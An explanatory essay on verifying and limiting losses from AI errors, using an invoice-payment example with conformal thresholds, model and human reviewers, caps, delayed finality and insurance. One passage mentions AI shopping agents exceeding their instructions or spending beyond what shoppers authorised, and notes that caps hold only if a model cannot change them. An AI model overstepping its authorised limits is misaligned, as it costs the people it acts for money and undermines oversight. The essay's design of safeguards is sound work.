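Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. Each patient would prefer a range that has a 95% chance of being right in their own case.

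Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014), who proved that no useful method can guarantee, without further assumptions, that its ranges will contain the true outcome at a chosen rate for each individual input. If the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of the data, and inputs vary so finely that the same one practically never recurs, the ranges must be infinitely wide on average for almost every input. This is because the examples used to set the ranges don't include the new input. Its outcomes could be completely different from those for similar inputs and the examples would look the same, so only a range that covers every possible outcome is safe.

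The invoice company has the same problem with a layout it has never seen. It can assume that similar invoices produce similar errors, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption. Exact checks such as Freivalds' test avoid this problem because they examine the output itself instead of predicting its quality from other cases.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker promise, that the ranges are right for at least 95% of every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. An easy way to achieve this is to make the ranges right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if all the errors fell in a single group that made up 10% of patients, they would affect only 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can give substantially narrower ranges. Similarly, if the invoice company wants errors to affect at most 1% of any group that makes up 1% of its invoices, it has to reduce its overall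 error rate to one in 10,000.

About 20 of the 2,000 invoices in the company's calibration set would be hard ones, and these would account for 14 of the 40 errors. The threshold lets 19 errors through. If the system is confident when it misreads a faded scan, those 19 could include all 14. The company would then pay 70% of its hard invoices wrongly while still keeping its overall promise of 1% errors. It can do better if it names the groups of invoices in advance.

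If the company can recognise faded scans before processing them, it can calibrate them separately, which takes at least 99 labelled examples. The 1% limit then applies to faded scans alone, and the system will probably withhold most of them. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues apply the most cautious setting among the groups an input belongs to. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) provides a guarantee for each group when filtering claims from texts. Each group needs its own examples, which limits the number of groups. A group's guarantee is also still an average over its members.

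### When the inputs or the model change

Exchangeability fails as soon as new cases differ from the calibration set. Suppose the company takes on new suppliers, and hard invoices increase from 1% to 5% of the total. If the threshold lets through all the errors on hard invoices and 5 of the 26 on ordinary ones, as it might in the example above, the company now sends out about 370 wrong payments a day, or 3.7%, although it calibrated for 1%.

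If the company knows how the mix has changed, it can weight each calibration example. The weight is how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were in the calibration set. A hard invoice then counts as five examples, and the threshold has to rise until at most four of the 14 errors on hard invoices are above it. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) notes that this restores the guarantee when the weights are known. They are easy to calculate for two groups, but for free text they have to be estimated.

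Weights don't help if the model changes and the inputs stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) gave models the same questions as before but also showed them other agents' answers, which changed their own. Each question was as common as before, so every weight was 1 and the threshold didn't move. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models. Tests that kept the calibration settings substantially overstated the models' reliability under other settings. The company therefore needs to recalibrate whenever it changes anything about the model.

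Chen and colleagues tested claim filtering on text unlike the text used to set the threshold. When they set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's claims, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the share to the target but left many more answers empty. Adding too few did not solve the problem, and in practice nobody knows the right number.

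A confidence threshold can still work when the answers being judged change after calibration. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. This was a fairly mild change, since the judges and the kind of task stayed the same.

Online methods make the threshold a little stricter after each error that gets through and a little looser after each correct output. This keeps the long-run error rate near the target, even if nobody knows what has changed. But someone has to find the errors, and at a rate of one in 10,000, the clerk who audits 120 payments a day would find one about every 83 working days. The threshold would therefore respond very slowly.

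Deliberate attacks are even harder to handle. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* points out that an attacker can change the input after seeing any estimate the defender makes, so there is no fixed mix of inputs from which to calculate weights.

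## Having a second model or a person review the output

Suppose a supplier's invoice includes $180 for express delivery, and the contract allows this charge only for urgent orders. A reviewer has to read the contract, the order and the emails to judge whether the order was urgent, because no formula can settle this. The company can give this job to a second model, a clerk or both.

### Setting up a model reviewer

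A model reviewer works from a rubric that lists the criteria and the verdicts the reviewer can give on each. For the delivery charge, one criterion might be whether anyone at the company asked for express delivery. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe two ways to use a rubric. The reviewer can judge all the criteria in one request, or judge them one at a time so that its impression of one doesn't influence the others. Their rubrics also let the reviewer answer that it couldn't assess a criterion.

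The reviewer needs the sources too, because without the contract and the emails it can only judge whether a payment looks plausible. It should work in a separate context, without seeing the first model's reasoning, because that reasoning could lead it to the same mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites earlier findings that model judges favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. The prompt should also include an instruction to look for faults. In the paper's experiments, the reviewing model had to accept an answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument.

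### How many errors model reviewers miss

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial tools review them. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the reviewers combined caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the gain came from using different reviewers. The combined total includes any error that at least one reviewer noticed, whereas a vote would require a majority to notice it. Pooling also collects every reviewer's false alarms. Litvak didn't measure these, but GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers.

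All seven errors that every reviewer missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported everything they measured. A rubric may help reviewers catch omissions by listing what must be present, such as a signed delivery note.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often reviewers accept right and wrong answers. One model defended its answer to a multiple-choice question while a second model, the reviewer, questioned it. The table counts only answers that the reviewer accepted and the first model never changed. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder.

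| Answering model | Reviewer | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54.2% | 4.4% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 |

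In the last row, answers the reviewer accepted were slightly less likely to be right than unreviewed ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reviewer may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims, and challenged only those it partly understood. A company therefore can't assume a reviewer that works on routine cases will also work on hard ones, where it needs review most.

### Different kinds of judge with the same mistakes

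A reviewer that works differently from the first model might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in September 2026 and added a second system in October. They compared language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. All the models judged the same 5,003 items that people had already judged, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

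The researchers selected 84 graded items on which Jev was wrong and most confident. Three language models judged each item, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

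These shared errors limit how much a company gains by escalating uncertain verdicts from a cheap judge to a better one. With the cheaper language models as the second stage, escalation often cut costs by more than half, but it never raised accuracy more than 2.7 percentage points above the best single judge.

Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. Among the items that several people had judged, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on ones they disagreed about. Most of the judges also gave lower grades than people did, possibly because the human raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention. The invoice company could add examples of urgent and ordinary orders to its rubric, though Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test whether examples help.

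### What human reviewers catch

People also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. If clerks did equally well on payments, review would raise the invoice company's accuracy from 98% to only 98.7%. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they noticed the AI's rating was wrong.

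One reason people miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A form that approves a payment with one click but asks for a written explanation of every rejection is therefore badly designed.

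The choice of reviewer also matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people gave up their own identification of an object to follow wrong AI advice. The rate was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The experiment didn't measure how often people overlook a problem because the AI failed to mention it.

### When errors become rare

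A reviewer finds errors less often as the model improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a reviewer should then keep looking. Suppose a share w of outputs is wrong, and finding an error takes κ minutes on average. After t minutes, the reviewer has missed an error with probability e^(−t/κ), so a share w × e^(−t/κ) of outputs still contains an undetected one. If an error that gets through takes C more minutes of work than one caught in review, looking longer saves time overall only while this share is above κ/C.

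The example has so far assumed that the invoice company's clerks never make a mistake. Suppose instead that they need a minute on average to find an error. Two minutes of their work costs $1, so a $400 error costs as much as 800 minutes of work, and the limit is one in 800.

| Wrong before review | Most economical review time | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8 minutes | 1 in 800 |
| 0.5% | 1.4 minutes | 1 in 800 |
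| 0.2% | 0.5 minutes | 1 in 800 |
| 0.1% | None | 1 in 1,000 |

A better model saves the clerks time, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong payments until errors are so rare that review is no longer worthwhile. To cut the error rate from 2% to the company's target of one in 10,000, the clerks would have to spend 5.3 minutes on every payment.

This assumes that the clerks know the error rate. If the true rate is 2% and they believe it is 0.2%, they stop after half a minute, and one payment in 80 goes out wrong. Lijo tested the same mistake with an AI reviewer that checked business briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo gave it a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

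People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, though they don't calculate their attention this way. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it in tasks such as searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons. Airports counter it by adding images of fake weapons to some scans. The invoice company could plant wrong payments among those its clerks review and remove them before any money goes out. The share of planted errors each clerk catches would also help the company estimate how many real errors get through.

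### The two-person rule

Many banks require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it. The rule makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. It prevents honest mistakes only when the second person notices them, and there is little published evidence on how often that happens. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and sent them almost $900 million. Three people had handled the payment, and all three misunderstood the same software settings.

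Having an AI system prepare payments and a clerk approve them would formally satisfy the rule, but a clerk who sees the model's answer first may simply accept it. For large payments, the company could have the clerk enter the amount and account number from the invoice without seeing the model's version, and have a program compare the two. The clerk then can't approve a payment without reading the invoice, although the clerk and the model may still misread a smudged digit the same way.

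### More output than people can review

At two minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 payments would take about 42 clerks. Models can produce work much faster than a company can hire reviewers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* reported that the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. By November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 37,966 candidates, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376.

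The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the software's maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate may differ for the remaining candidates because the programme prioritises the most serious findings. Projects that don't want to wait can sign up for Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, which sends them unreviewed reports that the maintainers then have to check themselves.

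*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double each developer's output with AI and reached that goal in April 2026. By then, the number of code changes had tripled but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many changes to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
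| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise, which is some evidence that less human review did not cause a large increase in obvious failures. But the revert rate leaves out undiscovered security holes, code that is hard to maintain and bugs that developers fix with a new change. He and colleagues found no rise in repairs after changes were merged either, but they call such measures coarse. And if the share of reverted changes stays the same while output doubles, the number of reverted changes also doubles.

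Review has become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that reviewers now write about half as many comments per line as in early 2024. Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers handled about 10% more changes, with 14% more comments on each.

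### Evidence files

A company can also make each review easier. In Lijo's model, if the invoice company's clerks found an error in 30 seconds on average instead of a minute, the most economical review time at a 2% error rate would fall from 2.8 to 1.7 minutes, and only half as many errors would get through.

A model can make its output easier to review by recording what it relied on. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Matsakis (2026) describes a method for requirements that no program can test, such as displaying a warning prominently on every relevant form. The AI agent that does the work also writes an evidence file, which lists the inputs it used, such as pieces of code and tests, and explains why they satisfy the requirement. A program checks that the file exists and that its inputs are accurate. If someone later changes one of the inputs, the check fails and the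 agent has to reconsider its reasoning. The program can't judge the explanation, but other agents can re-examine it later, and better models may find mistakes that earlier ones missed.

For the delivery charge, the file might quote the contract clause and the email that asked for express delivery. A program can confirm that both quotations are genuine, so the clerk only has to decide whether they justify the charge. But the file may leave out a later email that cancelled the request, and Litvak's results suggest that reviewers are bad at noticing what is missing.

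### Questioning a model until its claim is proved

Zhang and colleagues turn a person's questions to a model into an interactive proof. The verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes, unlike the error-free programs in the earlier examples.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything this requires, for example that no speaker is in two sessions at once. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a randomly chosen requirement exposes it with probability at least 1/100, whatever the model answers. Let f be the highest probability with which a false claim can pass a check that the organiser carries out correctly, here 0.99. Let h be the lowest probability that the organiser does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every check that the organiser gets wrong passes, so a false claim passes a round with probability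 at most

g = 1 − h(1 − f).

The organiser chooses an acceptable risk δ of accepting a false claim, starts with an evidence value of 1, and then:

1. draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records;
2. rejects the claim if the check fails;
3. divides the evidence value by g if the check passes;
4. accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, and otherwise draws again, rejecting the claim if the planned number of rounds runs out.

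This procedure accepts a false claim with probability at most δ. In each round, a false claim passes with probability at most g. If it passes, the value is divided by g. Otherwise, the organiser rejects the claim and the value drops to zero. The value therefore can't grow on average, and its average never exceeds 1. If the value reached 1/δ with probability greater than δ, its average would exceed 1.

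The bound holds even if the model lies and adapts its answers, but it depends on h, the organiser's minimum reliability in every round. The organiser must be at least this reliable even when the model gives accurate answers in a confusing form, so an average success rate isn't enough to establish h. Zhang and colleagues have not tested this on people, and the values in their examples are assumptions.

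In one of these examples, a person checks a matrix product with Freivalds' test, where f is 1/2. If the person carries out each check correctly about 99% of the time, five rounds limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, and a correct product passes at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly is harder, and the person is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the risk could be as high as 6.2%.

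The method works much less well for the schedule. With h = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organiser would need 332 passed checks, while an organiser who made no mistakes could settle the question by checking each of the 100 requirements once. Random checks are more useful when a false claim breaks many requirements. If a bad schedule always broke at least ten of the 100 and the organiser carried out 99% of the checks correctly, 29 passed checks would be enough. A correct schedule would then pass at least about 75% of the time, provided the model always supplied the right records.

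## Limiting the loss from a wrong output, as clearing houses do

Some wrong outputs will get past every check, but the invoice company can still limit the losses they cause. Clearing houses have long dealt with a similar problem in financial markets. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if either defaults. It can't prevent every default, so it collects money in advance and sets rules for who pays when one happens.

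### How a clearing house covers a missed payment

Suppose a factory agrees to buy 10,000 megawatt-hours of next year's electricity from a power company at €50 each. If the price falls and the factory goes bankrupt, the power company has to sell the electricity for less. A clearing house takes on this risk by replacing the contract with two others. It buys the electricity from the power company and sells it to the factory, both at €50. If either side defaults, the clearing house must still honour its contract with the other.

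Under the international standards for clearing houses, CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), a clearing house should revalue every contract at least once a day. If the price drops to €45, the factory pays the clearing house €50,000 that day, which the clearing house passes on to the power company. These daily payments, known as variation margin, stop losses from building up.

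The factory also deposits initial margin, which covers price changes between its last daily payment and the moment the clearing house finds another buyer. If the factory defaults and the price drops another €3 in that time, the clearing house loses €30,000. An initial margin of €40,000 would cover this, but a drop of €6 would leave the clearing house €20,000 short.

CPSS-IOSCO require initial margin to cover at least 99% of the estimated distribution of such losses. This guarantee holds only on average and depends on the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, the loss could exceed the margin in about one default in 100. A clearing house must therefore hold enough extra money to survive the default of the member that would cause the largest loss in extreme but plausible market conditions. Clearing houses that handle riskier products, or that are systemically important in several jurisdictions,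 must hold enough to survive the default of the two members that would cause the largest losses.

Much of the extra money usually comes from a default fund that all members pay into. After a default, the clearing house uses its resources in a fixed order called the waterfall. It typically starts with the defaulter's margin and fund contribution, then uses some of its own capital, and then the other members' contributions. This gives members a reason to limit their risks and the clearing house a reason to be careful about whom it admits.

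These safeguards usually work. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, a London clearing house had to unwind 66,390 of Lehman's interest rate contracts, with a face value of $9 trillion. It used only about a third of Lehman's margin, and no other member lost money (Bank for International Settlements (BIS), *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart*, 2018). According to BIS's *CCP failures* (2018), only three clearing houses had failed in the previous 50 years, each after members did not pay the margin they owed.

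### The 2018 default at Nasdaq Clearing

A much smaller portfolio caused more trouble ten years later. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. On September 10, 2018, the gap between them widened by €5.56 in one day. The Swedish clearing house Nasdaq Clearing asked Aas for more margin, and when he couldn't pay in full, it declared him in default the next morning. It then invited four other members to an auction of his position. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral.

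| Money, in order of use | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Aas's collateral | Not public | All |
| Nasdaq Clearing's own capital, first layer | €7 million | €7 million |
| Other commodity members' default fund | €166 million | €107 million |
| Nasdaq Clearing's own capital, second layer | About €19 million | None |

Quartz's *On the anniversary of Lehman’s collapse, a stunning trader default in Norway* cites a newspaper report that Aas lost €36 million in margin, but BIS found no public record of his collateral.

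Nasdaq Clearing's margin covered daily changes in the gap of up to about €4, and the gap had never changed by more than €1.60 in a day since 2011, according to its *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). But those seven years contained only about 1,700 trading days. By the rule of three, that many days without a change above €4 show only that such changes happen less than once in about 570 days, and only if the market stays the same.

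BIS points to two other weaknesses. Nasdaq Clearing had given Aas a 50% margin discount because it assumed that German and Nordic prices would continue to move together. It also charged him nothing extra for holding a large share of a shrinking market, although such positions are expensive to sell. Lehman's portfolio was far bigger, but it was fairly balanced and part of an even larger market.

The other members had to refill the default fund within days, each paying about 68% of its previous contribution. Nasdaq Clearing later returned about €20 million to them. It put their final losses at SEK 250–350 million, or roughly €24–33 million. In December, Nasdaq Clearing (2018) announced that it would keep SEK 200 million of its own money in the first layer until further notice, almost three times as much as before the default.

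The Swedish financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined the clearing house. Its *Warning and administrative fine* (2021) found that the clearing house had not properly checked whether its members had enough money. The clearing house had also announced that it had closed out Aas's position, when it had only offset the position with opposite contracts, and it held both for another ten months.

The fine also covered a mistake that Nasdaq Clearing discovered in November 2018 and reported to the regulator. In 2015, it had left out a currency conversion when it set up part of its margin calculation. Two specialists were supposed to check each other's work, but neither noticed. On the day of the report, members' margins were about €50 million too low. Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not assessed or established whether this mistake contributed to the losses from Aas's default.

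### Caps on what one output can commit

Clearing houses can limit how much exposure a member builds up, and a company can limit how much an AI system can commit. Suppose a program at the invoice company blocks every payment above $5,000 until a clerk approves it. The company can then lose no more than $5,000 on any payment the model sends on its own. This per-output guarantee limits the money at risk but doesn't ensure that the payment is right. It holds only if the model can't change the cap or approve its own payments.

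The company also needs a cap on the total paid, because a faulty model could send thousands of payments of $4,999. The company could set a daily limit for each supplier and another for all new bank accounts combined.

Card companies offer similar controls for AI agents that shop for people. In *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, Umoh describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which could let an agent watch ticket prices and buy seats within a set budget. Mastercard's technology chief wants the company to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, and wants a person to be able to refuse. Umoh points out that an agent could stay within its budget and still book a non-refundable flight for the wrong date. In September 2026, Adams reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard had both released products to manage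 the risks of AI agents. They are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

A cap that is too high doesn't help much. Regulators had set limits on positions in the electricity market, and Aas was within them when he defaulted.

### Delaying the moment when an action becomes final

A payment is final once nobody can reverse it. CPSS-IOSCO define final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer. They require payment systems to state exactly when settlement becomes final and when the sender can no longer cancel, and to complete final settlement by the end of the day on which the payment is due. The law determines when these payments become final, whereas Bitcoin offers only probabilistic finality.

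Nabilou argues in *Probabilistic Settlement Finality in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* that the law can't provide complete certainty either, because bankruptcy law sometimes puts fairness ahead of finality. He thinks the important difference is that conventional systems have institutions, including clearing houses, to deal with the remaining risk, and Bitcoin does not.

Finality protects whoever receives the money, even if the sender made a mistake. Once a wrong payment is final, the invoice company has to either ask the supplier to return it or go to court. The company can avoid this by holding payments for a while before sending them. Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

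A delay is useful only if someone looks for errors in the meantime. In the earlier example, the clerk who audits 120 payments a day has a 70% chance of finding an error on the first day if the error rate rises to 1%. If that day's payments have already gone out, about 100 of them are wrong, costing $40,000. If the company holds the payments until the clerk has finished, it can still stop the wrong ones. Suppliers often wait weeks for their money anyway, so an extra day makes little difference.

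Staged release limits how many outputs a new version of a system can affect. Amazon's CodeDeploy, a service for updating software, has a setting that sends 10% of the traffic to the new version and the other 90% five minutes later. This can catch a version that crashes, but not one that makes wrong payments nobody notices for weeks.

The invoice company could instead give a new model 100 of its 10,000 payments a day and have clerks check them all. If the clerks find no errors in three days, the rule of three puts the new model's error rate below 1%, but showing that it meets the target of one in 10,000 would take 300 working days. A staged release can therefore stop a very bad version early but can't show that a version is good enough.

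### Actions that happen together or not at all

On June 26, 1974, the German authorities closed Herstatt, a bank, at 3:30 p.m. Earlier that day, other banks had paid it German marks in exchange for dollars that it was due to pay in New York. Herstatt's bank in New York then stopped all of Herstatt's outgoing payments, so the other banks received nothing for their marks. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), a BIS article, recounts how banks then began to delay their own payments until they had confirmation that the other side had paid. Currency trading stopped until central banks signalled that they would provide enough money.

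The solution was payment-versus-payment, in which the payment in one currency becomes final if and only if the payment in the other does. CLS, the largest such system, opened in 2002 and now settles payments in 18 currencies. Unlike a clearing house, it doesn't take over the trade. If the other side defaults, a bank keeps its money but has to find a new trading partner, possibly at a worse price.

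The protection is still incomplete after half a century. In April 2025, payment-versus-payment covered $5.2 trillion a day, or 36% of currency settlements. Another $1.4 trillion a day had no protection, and about a quarter of that could have gone through a payment-versus-payment system.

Databases offer the same kind of protection. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, lets a program group several changes into a transaction and then makes either all of them or none. If an AI agent moves money between two budgets in one transaction, it can't take the money out of the first without adding it to the second.

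A database transaction can't include a payment by an outside bank, however. If the invoice company's system crashes after sending a payment but before recording it, the company may pay twice. To prevent this, the company can use a single transaction to create the payment order and mark the invoice as processed. A separate program then sends the order to the bank with a unique number, so the bank can recognise and reject a duplicate.

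The company can also link payment to delivery by having a program release a payment only when the warehouse has recorded all the goods on the invoice. But linking actions doesn't make them correct. If the model has copied the wrong bank account, the money will go to the wrong place even though the goods have arrived.

### Setting money aside

If the invoice company meets its target, it makes 250 wrong payments a year on average, at a total cost of $100,000. If errors are independent and each costs exactly $400, there is a 99% chance that it will make no more than about 288 in a given year. A reserve of about $115,000 would cover that many, meeting the same 99% standard as initial margin.

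But suppose the model's developer releases an update and the new version gets 1% of accepted payments wrong. If the company takes 25 working days to notice, it will make 2,500 wrong payments and lose $1 million. The reserve covers normal year-to-year variation but only about a ninth of the loss from one bad update.

Clearing houses can't solve this problem with larger deposits alone. Varma writes in *Lessons from the Nasdaq Clearing Default* that margin by itself can hardly cover more than 99.9% of the risk. He once calculated that even margins of eight standard deviations would cover only 99.95% in India's stock index futures market. He also recommends a separate default fund for each market, so that a disaster in one doesn't stop the others. Similarly, if the invoice company also used AI to approve customer refunds, it could give refunds their own limit and reserve.

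Some companies make others provide the reserve. PayPal, for example, holds back part of some merchants' income for a set period to cover refunds and disputes. A company that hires an AI vendor to process invoices could similarly hold back part of the vendor's fee until it has finished its audits.

### Insurance and warranties for AI errors

Insurance can cover losses that are too large and too rare for a reserve. Many businesses have relied on general cyber or professional liability policies that didn't mention AI. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, from the US law firm Fenwick, warns that insurers have been adding AI exclusions to these policies ahead of renewals in 2026. Each kind of policy has its own exclusions, so a company with several policies may still have no cover for a particular loss. The unsigned website agentinsured-eu reports that Beazley and QBE are instead developing caps on AI claims,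 at about 10% of a policy's total limit.

Specialised policies have started to fill the gap. In April 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched one with underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. According to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*, it covers legal costs and liabilities when an AI system doesn't perform as intended or when its errors or hallucinations cause damage. Armilla raised the maximum cover to $25 million per organisation in January 2026 (Armilla, 2026). The agentinsured-eu page *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* lists medical diagnostics and mental health applications as ineligible.

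The policy doesn't necessarily pay for an individual wrong answer. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* describes how Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up. Armilla's policy would have covered this if the chatbot had performed far below expectations. By that standard, if a system is expected to be right 98% of the time and is, the policy may not pay for the other 2%. Liability insurance also covers claims by other people, but the invoice company loses its own money when it overpays a supplier, so it would need to ask whether the policy covers that at all.

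Fortune (2025) reported that the insurer AIUC has written a standard for AI agents, and that independent auditors try to make each agent give false answers, leak data or act dangerously. Insurance costs less for safer agents, which gives developers a financial reason to reduce errors, much as margin gives traders a reason to limit their risks.

Warranties can put the cost on the vendor directly. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends business customers who face copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products and pays any resulting damages, provided they used the required safeguards. The commitment doesn't cover output that is simply wrong. Munich Re's aiSure insurance supports a broader promise, in which a vendor guarantees that its model will reach an agreed level of performance and Munich Re covers the cost if it falls short. This guarantee also applies to average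 performance, since the model can meet the agreed level and still make mistakes.

Armilla advises companies to ask whether their insurance policies exclude guarantees they have made to customers, and who decides whether AI caused a loss.

Nobody has settled who pays when a shopping agent exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a November discussion at a banking conference. Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A bank may also see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. An enforcement attorney from New York argued that the AI provider should bear the loss.

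### Where the comparison with clearing houses fails

A clearing house only has to replace money. If the power company is owed €50,000 and receives €50,000 from the default fund, it has all it was owed. A patient who receives the wrong treatment because of a model's diagnosis may get compensation, but money may not restore their health. Money also can't make a leaked secret secret again, and caps don't help much with secrets because a password is only a few characters long. For outputs like these, the company has to prevent the harm, for example by having a person approve the output before anyone acts on it.

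Clearing houses also have matched positions, so whatever one side of a cleared contract loses, the other gains. The clearing house mostly passes money along and is exposed only when someone stops paying. Some AI errors also just move money from one party to another. If the invoice company overpays a supplier, the supplier has the money and may return it. But if a model wrongly tells a customer that a machine is safe to use and the machine catches fire, no one has a matching gain to return.

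Setting margin requires an estimate of possible losses, and Nasdaq Clearing's estimate was too low even though it had years of daily prices to work from. Companies that use AI usually know much less about their possible losses. They may not discover an error for months, they have few records of what past errors cost, and the model may have changed since those errors occurred.

The biggest difference between clearing houses and AI insurers is how many failures can happen at once. The standards require a clearing house to survive the default of its one or two largest members. A faulty version of a popular model can fail for every customer on the same day. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. The insurer will pay out an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, $18 million will be enough in more than 99% of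 years. But if all the companies use the same model and it fails for all of them or none, the insurer will pay nothing in 99% of years and $1 billion in the remaining 1%. Insuring companies that use different models only partly reduces this risk, because different models share many errors.

The waterfall also makes the defaulter pay first, which gives each member a reason to avoid defaulting. A model has no money to lose, so this incentive works only if a contract makes the vendor pay. The vendor may be unable to pay if all its customers make claims at once.

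Finally, compensation doesn't correct the output. If an insurer refunds the invoice company for a payment to the wrong account, the supplier still hasn't been paid and the company's books are still wrong. The company may also have used the same account number for later payments. Someone still has to find and correct every error the wrong output caused.

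## Combining the checks and recording the evidence

The invoice company can run each payment through several of these methods, in an order that saves the expensive ones for the payments that need them:

1. Split the task, so that the model does only what a simpler program can't.
2. Run cheap, exact checks on every payment.
3. Repeat the work or, preferably, check it in a different way.
4. Withhold payments with low confidence scores.
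5. Have clerks review everything that the earlier steps rejected or withheld.
6. Cap the remaining payments and hold them for a while.

Splitting the task can remove one kind of error. If the model reads only the supplier's name and the total, and a program looks up the bank account in the supplier's file, the model can no longer copy the wrong account, though it can still pick the wrong supplier. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this as standard practice in safety engineering, where engineers separate the parts of a system that prevent harm from the rest and keep those parts small and simple.

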